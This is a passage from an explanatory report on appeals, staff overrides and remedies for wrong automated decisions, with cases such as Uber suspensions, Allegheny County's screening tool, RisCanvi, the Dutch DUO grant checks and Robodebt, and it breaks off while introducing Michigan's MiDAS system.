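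The short length of the suspensions is a weaker defence of the procedure. If an account closes on a Friday evening and reopens on Monday, an appeal that takes a week can only confirm that the driver should have been working. To remedy this, Uber would have to pay her for the lost weekend or have someone review the case before suspending her. Suspending first can protect passengers, because a driver who really is inflating fares could overcharge more of them before anyone reviews the case. A platform could address that risk by suspending first, having a person check each suspension within an hour or two, and paying drivers it had suspended by mistake. The software would still be deciding alone until that check, which a regulator might not accept.

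PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. But announced fines often shrink. Uber is also contesting the penalties from 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines.

Even if the fine is upheld in full, the money will go to the state, not the drivers. The regulator rules on whether the company broke the law, not on whether a particular driver should get her account back and be repaid for lost fares, as an appeal would. Drivers who want compensation have to bring further claims. Swissinfo reports that Worker Info Exchange International, led by the British former driver James Farrar, has started a collective action in the Netherlands on behalf of around 240,000 drivers. Ben Ali and Dehaye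 are preparing another with about 19,000 drivers. Ben Ali calculates that claims could reach around €40,000 per driver, or €760 million for this second group, but his figure includes years of poor working conditions as well as lost accounts.

The drivers got a finding that Uber had treated them unlawfully, but it came about six years after the complaint reached CNIL and took the efforts of the drivers, a union and two organisations. That was far too slow for a driver who wanted to get back to work within days.

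### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's *Platform Work Directive* (2024) has since introduced quicker procedures for people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Its rules on automated management generally cover self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because platforms often dispute that drivers are employees. The directive deals with most parts of an appeal.

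| Part of an appeal | What the directive requires of the platform |
|---|---|
| Channel | A contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision |
| Deadline | A reply to a request for review within two weeks |
| Evidence | Written reasons for a suspension, no later than the day it takes effect |
| Reviewer | Staff with the authority to override automated decisions, whom the platform may not punish for doing so |
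| Reasoned answer | A written reply that is precise and properly substantiated |

If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or switching it off.

Under these rules, an employee would have had to decide on every suspension for a suspected detour, however short, and the driver would have received written reasons the same day. Written reasons are still weaker than the evidence. A driver could answer "unnecessary detours on 4 May" by saying that the police had closed the road, but could not answer "irregular trip behaviour" that way, and the two sides would argue about how specific the reasons have to be. An employee who approved every suspension on a list would also formally comply with the rules.

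The directive's right to a review does not apply to people who count as business users under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaints procedure. A self-employed driver might have to find out which rules cover her before she can request a review or file a complaint.

She also needs her own country to pass a law, because an EU directive instructs governments to legislate, and a worker generally can't rely on it against a private company until they have. The deadline for those laws is 2 December 2026. IO+ reported in late August 2026 that member states were still working on them. Where a government is late, drivers depend on the GDPR, which the French drivers used.

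### How often appeals succeed

Few organisations publish how many people appeal against their decisions and how many of them win, but American health insurance is an exception. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people aged 65 and over. For many treatments, the doctor must get the insurer's approval in advance, which is called prior authorisation. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses the figures insurers report to the government. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) found that insurers refused 3.2 million requests (6.4%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

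By these figures, about 374,000 refusals led to an appeal, and about 306,000 of those appeals succeeded. Around 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. If the same share of these would have been overturned on appeal, another 2.3 million patients could have had treatment that their insurer refused. If none would have been, fewer than 1 in 10 of all refusals could have been overturned. The true share is probably somewhere in between, because doctors are more likely to spend time on an appeal that they expect to win. The high success rate among the few refusals that were appealed therefore does not show that most wrong refusals were corrected.

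An appeal can succeed even when the insurer's refusal was reasonable on the papers it had, for example if the doctor left out a test result and sent it with the appeal. The rent-support caseworker likewise applied the rule correctly to two documents. Whether the insurer judged badly or lacked information matters less to the patient, because either way she qualified and did not get what she needed until somebody appealed.

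In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives people a way to challenge online platforms that remove their posts or suspend their accounts. The platform must run its own complaints system and may not decide complaints by automated means alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, though its decision does not bind the platform. This normally costs the user little or nothing, and the platform pays most of the fees, which removes some of the burden that worried Mashaw.

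According to the European Commission, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These services have hundreds of millions of users in Europe, so very few people get that far, and those who do have usually been persistent. A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean the original decision was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, found for the user in more than three-quarters of its early decisions, but it decided many of them by default because the platform had not sent the disputed content.

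The Medicare and platform figures both mix decisions made by people with decisions made by software, so neither measures how often an AI system is wrong. The people who appeal also aren't a random sample of those refused. They know they can appeal, have the time, and believe they will win or have a doctor or union that believes they will. Many people don't know they can appeal. According to PPC Land, a survey that the Dutch regulator published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

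Separate figures for automated decisions would not be hard to produce. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to tell users whether they used automated means to reach a decision, so a dispute body could record this in each case and publish separate reversal rates for automated and other decisions. The rent-support office could similarly compare the number of successful appeals with the number of refusals in each group. Group B's 12 corrections among 2,200 refusals might then look like a sign of accuracy, unless somebody also asked the people who had not appealed.

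## Frontline users: when staff can overrule the system

An appeal starts only after a refusal has done some damage. The software gave the application a 5, but the caseworker at the rent-support office clicked the button, so she could have stopped the refusal before the letter went out. Approving the application despite the score would have been an override, a frontline user's decision to depart from a system's output. The big advantage of an override over an appeal is that the applicant doesn't have to suspect a mistake, meet a deadline or even know that software was involved.

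So far the office has refused everyone who scores below 6. Suppose it now adds an "approve anyway" button to the caseworkers' screens. The button gives them the formal power to override the system. They also need the practical ability to recognise a wrong output and act on it during an ordinary working day, and the office has to spend money to provide that.

Routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to count as human intervention under the GDPR, according to National Law Review.

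### What the ability consists of

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and set out four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively.

| Condition | What it means | At the rent-support office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the system or its effects | The "approve anyway" button works, and nobody automatically reverses the approval |
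| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation to see what to do | She can find out that a document is missing |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She can still concentrate on the fiftieth file of the day |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | She would rather find a mistake than clear her queue |

To overrule the system, the caseworker needs information beyond the score, time to use it, authority to act on it, and no penalty for disagreeing. A button alone may not give her authority. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores what the person decides. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, apply the same idea to medicine. If a doctor disputes a diagnosis suggested by software, the doctor's correction has to take effect, or there is no point in having a doctor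 check.

Employers influence the intentions of staff who oversee AI. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also make sure that the hiring software is fair. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. The quality of the job also matters. People who oversee AI need stimulating work, autonomy and a sense that their contribution matters, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on design workshops, but a caseworker who spends the day clicking "confirm" has none of these.

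### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, one of the postponed duties, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Sterz and colleagues quote it, the system must enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
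- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires deployers to give these people the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, though a regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to do the job.

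Sterz and colleagues point out that the list in Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input. This matters to the rent-support applicant because the mistake in her case is in the input, so her caseworker could interpret the 5 correctly and still refuse her. Sterz and colleagues also find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law deals with what people do rather than what they want.

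### Nine minutes for each refusal

Suppose the office has five caseworkers who each work 160 hours a month. If they only reviewed the 5,200 refusals, they would have about 9 minutes for each. If they also decided the 520 appeals at half an hour each, they would have about 6 minutes per refusal.

Reading an application, its documents and any covering letter might take 6 minutes. Calling the applicant to ask what she sent might take another 10, including unanswered calls. The office could combine these checks in different ways.

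| Check | Hours a month | Would it find a lost document? |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 5,200 files | 520 | Only if something in the file mentions it |
| Read all the files and call everyone | 1,387 | Yes, if the applicant answers and remembers |
| Read all the files and call the 1,500 people who scored 4 or 5 | 770 | Yes, on the same condition |

The five caseworkers have 800 hours, so they can't call everyone. The third option fits in that time, though it leaves almost none for appeals. It works because a lost document lowers a score by 2 points, so anyone the office wrongly refused because of one lost document must have scored 4 or 5 instead of at least 6. The caseworkers would make 1,500 calls to find the 200 wrong refusals, or seven or eight calls for each one.

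Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the features that can help people oversee a system. But it depends on someone guessing what could go wrong. If the form instead added a zero to some incomes, a tenant who earned €1,100 would appear to earn €11,000. Her score would fall far below 4 and nobody would call her.

### A report for disagreeing, a click for agreeing

Even with enough time, people tend to rely on automated outputs instead of looking for information themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. It can cause omission errors, where people fail to act because the system didn't flag a problem, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong output despite evidence against it. The caseworker would make a commission error if she read a letter saying "I enclose proof for January, February and March" and refused the application because the score was 5.

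Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is usually right, it is rational to focus on something else, so automation bias is not simply laziness. About 1 in 26 of the office's refusals is wrong, so a caseworker who reviews 52 a day would come across about two mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research showing that training and explicit instructions to check the system at best reduce the bias.

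The design of the caseworkers' screen can make this worse. Suppose "confirm refusal" takes one click, while "approve anyway" opens a form that asks for written reasons and a supervisor's signature. Each caseworker handles 1,040 refusals a month. If the letters in 60 of those files made one caseworker suspect a missing document, and each form took ten minutes, disagreeing would take her 10 hours a month. Her supervisor would also receive 60 forms from her and perhaps five from a colleague who reads less carefully, and might conclude that she is the problem.

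An override can be mistaken, biased or a favour to a friend, so managers ask for a written reason that a reviewer can check. Research cited by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova in their study of a child-welfare hotline also suggests that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions. But if the office asks for reasons only when a caseworker disagrees with the system, she can still agree without thinking. Sterz and colleagues suspect that people who have to report overrides may accept an output they doubt if they can't think of a good explanation for overriding it.

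The office could instead ask for reasons in a random 1 in 20 of all refusals. At ten minutes each, that would take the team about 43 hours a month, and a caseworker would never know in advance which agreement with the system she might have to defend. The office could also ask for her own view before showing her the score. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer somewhat, though people like such systems less. For example, the caseworker could enter how many months of arrears the applicant claims. If she typed 3 from the letter and the system had counted 2, the difference would prompt a call. This would help only applicants who had mentioned the third month somewhere in their file.

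### Pennsylvania: staff who departed from wrong scores

A fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether staff notice wrong scores. Workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to pass on for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to pass the report on.

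The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by returning a zero where the records contained something else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that some workers therefore saw scores that were too low or too high. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. They left out cases in which the workers had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse.

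The call workers did pay attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but afterwards it investigated more of the high-scoring cases and fewer of the low-scoring ones. The workers did not follow it blindly either:

- They passed on 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, so they departed from the label about a third of the time.
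- When the label was itself a result of the fault, they passed on 57%.
- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they passed on almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the rest.

Later events support the workers' judgement on the underestimated cases. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

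This is good evidence that experienced staff can correct a system in practice, but the evidence is weaker for families whose scores were too high. Workers were clearly less likely to investigate overestimated cases only when the scores were in the highest range. More than half of the families wrongly labelled "mandatory" still faced an investigation, although some would have faced one anyway because of what the caller said. The recalculated score is also only what the model would have predicted from the right data, and that prediction could be wrong too.

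De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but they suggest it helped that the workers had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The rent-support caseworker has no second source of information unless the applicant wrote a letter. A caseworker trained after the score was introduced might not think to look for one.

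### Poland and Catalonia: what an override rate leaves open

In 2014 Poland's public employment service began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Software assigned the profile from 24 pieces of data. Some of the data came from an interview in which clerks had to match people's answers to fixed options. Clerks could reject the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, according to early statistics, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider the decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

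About 30% of unemployed people were placed in the third profile, for which job centres offered little in practice. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there. The law gave people no right to challenge the computer's result or ask for human intervention, so their best hope was often that the clerk would override it, though many did complain through administrative law. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided which data the system used, and the government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

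Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as a prisoner reoffending or breaking the terms of temporary leave. Staff interview each prisoner at least every six months and enter the answers, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 "validators" then decide whether the rating is appropriate. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a senior official said the validators' conclusion matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases.

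| | Who could depart from the output | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Call workers, with a supervisor's approval for "mandatory" cases | 34% of "mandatory" cases, and 43% of those with a false label |
| Poland | Job-centre clerks | Just under 1% |
| Catalonia | Prison validators | 5% or less |

The override rates in the table can't show which staff exercised real oversight and which rubber-stamped the output, because only the Allegheny researchers had anything to check the output against. At the rent-support office, caseworkers who corrected every wrong refusal without making errors of their own would override 200 refusals, or 3.8%. If they overrode 1%, or 52 refusals, all 52 overrides might be right, which would leave 148 wrong refusals in place. If they picked the 52 at random, only about two would be right, and the office would approve about 50 people who did not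 qualify.

In Catalonia the agreement rate is particularly hard to interpret. An external researcher who examined official figures from 2014 concluded that 82% of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong. Validators who agreed with most of those predictions may have had no better information, since no one can know at the time whether a particular prisoner will reoffend. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, more overrides might have kept more people in prison.

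Others are more critical. Martínez Cristóbal, in a socio-legal analysis of RisCanvi and another Spanish risk tool, argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgement. *Automating (In)Justice*, an audit of RisCanvi by Eticas, the firm that also examined Barcelona's job agency, found that psychologists and lawyers often don't fully understand how the tool works. Eticas compared public data, interviewed prisoners and staff, and judged RisCanvi unreliable and unfair. But Euronews (2024) reports that another audit, by Dribia, a firm with access to the justice ministry's data for 2015 to 2020, found no serious discriminatory bias by age, gender or nationality, but that the tool missed some young prisoners who were likely to reoffend.

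Staff discretion also carries risks. One of RisCanvi's creators told AlgorithmWatch that staff would not assess an illiterate Afghan prisoner and an Afghan industrial engineer in the same way, whatever the program's result. He offered this as an example of how professionals avoid bias, but the illiterate prisoner might see it as bias. AlgorithmWatch adds that a prisoner would find it very hard to appeal against the program's output, because judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker. The validators' formal power to overrule the program therefore weakens the prisoner's position even if they rarely use it.

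Validators also cannot correct an assessment that doesn't exist. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

HECAT, a research project on employment services, reports that trained caseworkers in Estonia have full discretion over a profiling tool similar in purpose to Poland's. That removes one obstacle Polish clerks reported, fear of their supervisors. The design is promising but unproven without figures on how often Estonian caseworkers disagree with the tool and whether they are right.

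### Nurses and clinical alerts

A nurse at the bedside often has information that software lacks. For example, a hospital might use a program that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by tracking patients' temperature, heart rate and white blood cell count. An alert may go off because a patient has just climbed the stairs, or because leukaemia has raised her white cell count, and the nurse can see or already knows the cause.

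Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that the program raises 160 alerts, of which 16 correctly identify a patient with sepsis. If the nurses follow every alert, 144 patients have unnecessary blood tests and perhaps antibiotics. If the nurses dismiss 102 alerts because they see another explanation, and are wrong about only two, they spare 100 patients this unnecessary care but delay treatment for two with sepsis. An override rate of 64% would reflect skill here, but the two delays could be fatal. A hospital might reasonably let nurses dismiss an alert as long as they check the patient again within half an hour.

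The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors with more experience of a disease are better placed to notice a wrong diagnosis, but Green cites a 2020 study in which an algorithm's mistakes made experts' judgements worse. A nurse's knowledge helps only if she can act on it. If she needs a doctor's signature to dismiss an alert but not to follow one, then for her, as for the caseworker, following the system is easier than overruling it. She also risks more by dismissing an alert than by following one. If she dismisses an alert and the patient dies, the log will show the dismissal, whereas if she follows a false alert, the patient has an unnecessary blood test and probably nobody asks why.

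### Checking a language model's draft

All these studies concern scores, risk levels or categories, which a person can accept or reject. A language model often produces text instead, such as a summary of an applicant's file or a draft refusal letter. The frontline user can edit this text, so it is less clear whether she has agreed with the system or overruled it. If the log keeps only the final version, nobody can tell whether she rewrote the draft or just signed it.

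Suppose the rent-support office used a model to summarise each file, and a caseworker could read the summary in 2 minutes. If the summary listed four dependants, she might notice that the application form listed two. If it left out the sentence in the covering letter about a third month of arrears, it would contain no false statement for her to notice. She could find the omission only by reading the letter, which would use up the time the summary was supposed to save.

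De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar worry about the Allegheny tool, which displayed a score but none of the data behind it. Showing the data might have helped workers spot the fault, but they might also have trusted the condensed version and stopped looking at the original records. The office could link each statement in a summary to its source, which would help caseworkers check for false statements but not for omissions. To find omissions, the office would need caseworkers to read some complete files without a summary and then compare what they found with the summaries.

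### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks that governments have put far too much faith in people's ability to catch such mistakes. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are solely automated, 14 emphasise that staff must have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument against them runs as follows:

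1. People do not reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Rules that require oversight therefore make flawed algorithms seem safe without making them safe.
3. The same rules shift the blame for harm from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.

He concludes that governments should stop treating human oversight as the main protection against harm.

Green bases the claim about people's ability on experiments and field studies. Police officers in London who used live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the score recommended releasing, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. Explanations did not help much, and sometimes led people to trust wrong outputs more. Green also finds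 it ironic that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

The irony applies best to predictions. A caseworker doesn't have to be better than the software at predicting to see that a letter mentions three months and the screen shows two. Green also acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign there that decisions on the highest-risk cases varied with the poverty of the family's neighbourhood, whereas the judges' decisions showed racial gaps. And the Polish clerks blamed a lack of time and fear of supervisors, both of which an employer can change. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says how much is an open question. He would make agencies provide evidence that their staff can oversee the software before relying on them to do so, and Poland's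 experience supports that requirement.

Green supports the claim about false security with *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

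Green's evidence shows that officials defend algorithms by pointing to human oversight, but not that they would have given up the algorithms without that defence. A government that dropped its oversight rules might simply automate more, which Green does not want either. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has worked out what makes it effective, and the AI Act requires it alongside testing, documentation and risk management. Green's argument is strongest where a human signature removes a protection. Genuine human involvement can do this under Article 22 of the GDPR, and in Catalonia the validators' role makes the algorithm's result harder to challenge.

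Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could not start until the public had been able to review this justification and a democratic process had approved it. The rent-support office could test its caseworkers by placing 100 files with a missing document among their normal work. If they noticed only 15, the office could no longer present the "approve anyway" button as a safeguard. A refused tenant's adviser could cite the result, which would help the tenant more than a promise that a person had checked her case.

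### The moral crumple zone

Green's claim about blame builds on the idea of a "moral crumple zone" from Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation. Elish uses the term for a situation in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, although that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, blaming this person protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

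In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a face-recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green writes that the three companies behind the technology immediately blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective because they chose to introduce the system.

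The detective could still have checked the match more carefully, as Green concedes. Sterz and colleagues' account allows several people to be responsible for the same harm. On their view, a person is morally responsible for something if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. Someone who lacks one of these is the wrong person to blame, even if she was the last to handle the decision, and blaming her makes her a crumple zone.

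*Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people overseeing a system sense whether they have a meaningful choice. In its experiment, participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. Other people may judge these overseers more harshly than they judge themselves. The finding also suggests a risk for affected people, since a caseworker who feels that her decisions make no difference has less reason to look for mistakes.

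If the decision to refuse the applicant became a scandal, an investigator would find staff ID 118 next to "refused" in the log. The caseworker had the power to approve the application, but the file contained two documents and she had about 9 minutes to read it. By Sterz and colleagues' test, she would be responsible if a covering letter mentioned the third month and she ignored it, and much less responsible if nothing in the file mentioned it. The software company built the form, and the office decided how many files she had to review. If the office disciplined her and closed the matter, the form would keep losing documents.

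## From one corrected case to everyone affected

Suppose the office accepts the applicant's third document instead of blaming her caseworker. It reverses its refusal, but the form still loses documents and the other people it harmed still have no rent support. An office that discovers a wrong refusal can provide any of four remedies without the others.

| Remedy | At the rent-support office | Who benefits |
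|---|---|---|
| Correcting the decision | Approve her application and pay her €300 a month from now on | The applicant, in future |
| Compensating the person | Pay for the months she missed, and for late fees or a forced move | The applicant, for the past |
| Finding others | Search for everyone whose document the form lost | Up to 2,400 people in a year |
| Repairing the system | Have the software company fix the form | Next month's applicants |

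The company could fix the form in an afternoon without telling anyone. The office's approval rate would return to 50%, but all its earlier refusals would stand.

### A year of lost documents

Suppose the form lost documents from January to December 2028, and the office discovered this on 31 December. The 200 people wrongly refused in January would each have missed 12 payments, the 200 refused in February would have missed 11, and so on. That adds up to 15,600 payments of €300, or €4.68 million, if everyone kept qualifying and nobody reapplied. The applicant, whom the office refused in March, would be owed €3,000.

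How many of the 2,400 people the office could find would depend on what the software logged and how long the office kept it.

| What the office has on 31 December | Wrongly refused people a search would identify |
|---|---|
| Files received and saved for each upload, kept all year | 2,400 |
| The same log, kept for six months | At most 1,200 |
| Only the inputs to the score, kept all year | None |

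With a full log of uploads, the office could search for "3 files received, 2 saved" and get a list of names. The search would not recover the lost files, so the office would have to ask people for them again or take their word for what the files contained. If the office kept logs for six months, the list would start in July and leave out the applicant.

With only the score's inputs, the office could still narrow the search to the roughly 18,000 people a year who scored 4 or 5. It could write to all of them, knowing that about 13% were owed money. If half of those owed money replied with proof, the office would reach 1,200 of the 2,400 and would have needlessly worried thousands of others.

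### Dutch student grants: 11 years

In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. Between 2012 and 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a score to help choose whom to check for falsely claiming to have left home. The score followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that it ran from 0 to 180 and was based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. Staff then chose whom to investigate, and inspectors visited students' homes. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based the three factors on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification.

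Students with a non-European migration background were more likely to score highly. Some people noticed this, although Holstege and colleagues write that it remained unnoticed for over ten years. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that it was known in 2010, during pilots of the checks, that staff mainly picked vocational students with non-Dutch-sounding surnames. Dutch News' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) describes a student who received an email accusing him of fraud and saw that DUO had sent it to 29 others, most of them from ethnic minorities. He won his case over €10,000, and his lawyer was one of two who raised concerns with DUO about profiling, but the checks continued.

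Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023. They spoke to 32 lawyers about 376 cases, according to Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that 97% of the students in court cases had a migration background and that DUO lost a quarter of the cases. The 97% was a strong warning of biased selection but not proof, because students who go to court may differ from those who pay.

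Stronger evidence came from joining DUO's records to information DUO did not hold. In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied figures on the origins of students at different stages of the checks, according to the outside auditor Algorithm Audit. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, later tested a method for cases where no such figures exist. Their software repeatedly splits people into groups to find groups with unusual rates of "high risk" scores, then tests the differences on a fifth of the data it has set aside. It found three groups among 214,599 students from 2014.

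| Group | Share rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 41% |

The groups' risk ratings naturally differ, since the software formed the groups from the same three facts DUO had used for the score. The important result is the link to migration background in the last column, and finding it still required the statistics office's figures. The software cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself, and Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for human judgement.

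The government apologised and, in November 2024, decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that the old selection process had produced since 2012. The Dutch Ministry of Education expected this to cover about 10,000 students. Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* breaks down the €61 million budget into €47 million for students and €14 million for administration. The agency wrote to the students without being asked, but its letter did not mention discrimination, so a student could have got her money back without learning why.

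Compensation followed separately. In the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the minister accepted that the state was liable. The state would offer €2,000 plus interest to the roughly 10,000 students who had lost money. They could instead ask for an individual assessment, which might produce less. Another 12,000, whom inspectors had visited but not penalised, would be offered €500. The estimated cost was €80 million, about half of it for administration. The minister accepted that some of the money would go to students who had cheated, because DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully in every case.

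The offers will not reach everyone automatically. Up to 4,000 students had home visits during the pilots between 2009 and 2012, but DUO's records are too poor for it to contact them, so they have to come forward themselves. Even for the later years, the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that contact details were sometimes missing or out of date. Repayments started in September 2025. The ministry expects to finish them in 2028 and the compensation in 2030.

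DUO has chosen students for checks at random since June 2023. It wants to develop a fairer risk model, but it does not have enough clean, reliable data from past checks to validate one.

### Robodebt: hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded repayment from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme relied on income averaging, a simple calculation rather than machine learning. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 for the year averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have had undeclared income throughout her claim. The arithmetic is correct, but it produces a debt she doesn't owe because it spreads her earnings over months when she had none.

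People who received these demands complained from the start. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, but the government continued it until November 2019. Deanna Amato, helped by a legal aid service, took a test case to the Federal Court, and that month the government conceded that her debt was invalid.

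Many others had already won at the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions. The Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records a minister telling parliament that the tribunal had rejected income averaging in 424 cases. The government neither appealed these rulings nor changed the scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the cases stayed out of public view because the government did not appeal. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable. Each person who won had her decision corrected, but the department kept sending the same demands to others.

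The scale became clear in a class action, a lawsuit brought on behalf of a group. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia recorded that the government had claimed debts from 433,000 people and that about 381,000 of them had paid some A$751 million. The government agreed to stop pursuing the invalid debts and to pay a further A$112 million, an average of less than A$300 per eligible person.

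A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, then examined what officials had known. Its evidence led to the first settlement being set aside, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The inquiry also found that the scheme had led to several suicides.

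The government could contact people because it had a list of those it had pursued. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that notices went out in November 2025 by post, email, text message or online inbox. But only people who registered by May 2026 can receive a payment. Fixed payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed ones from mid-2028. DUO requires less of people, since students who have lost money do not have to apply before receiving an offer.

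### Michigan: fraud findings without staff

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' records. By most accounts it applied programmed rules, not machine learning. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she no longer checked. If she did not reply within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from her wages or tax refunds.

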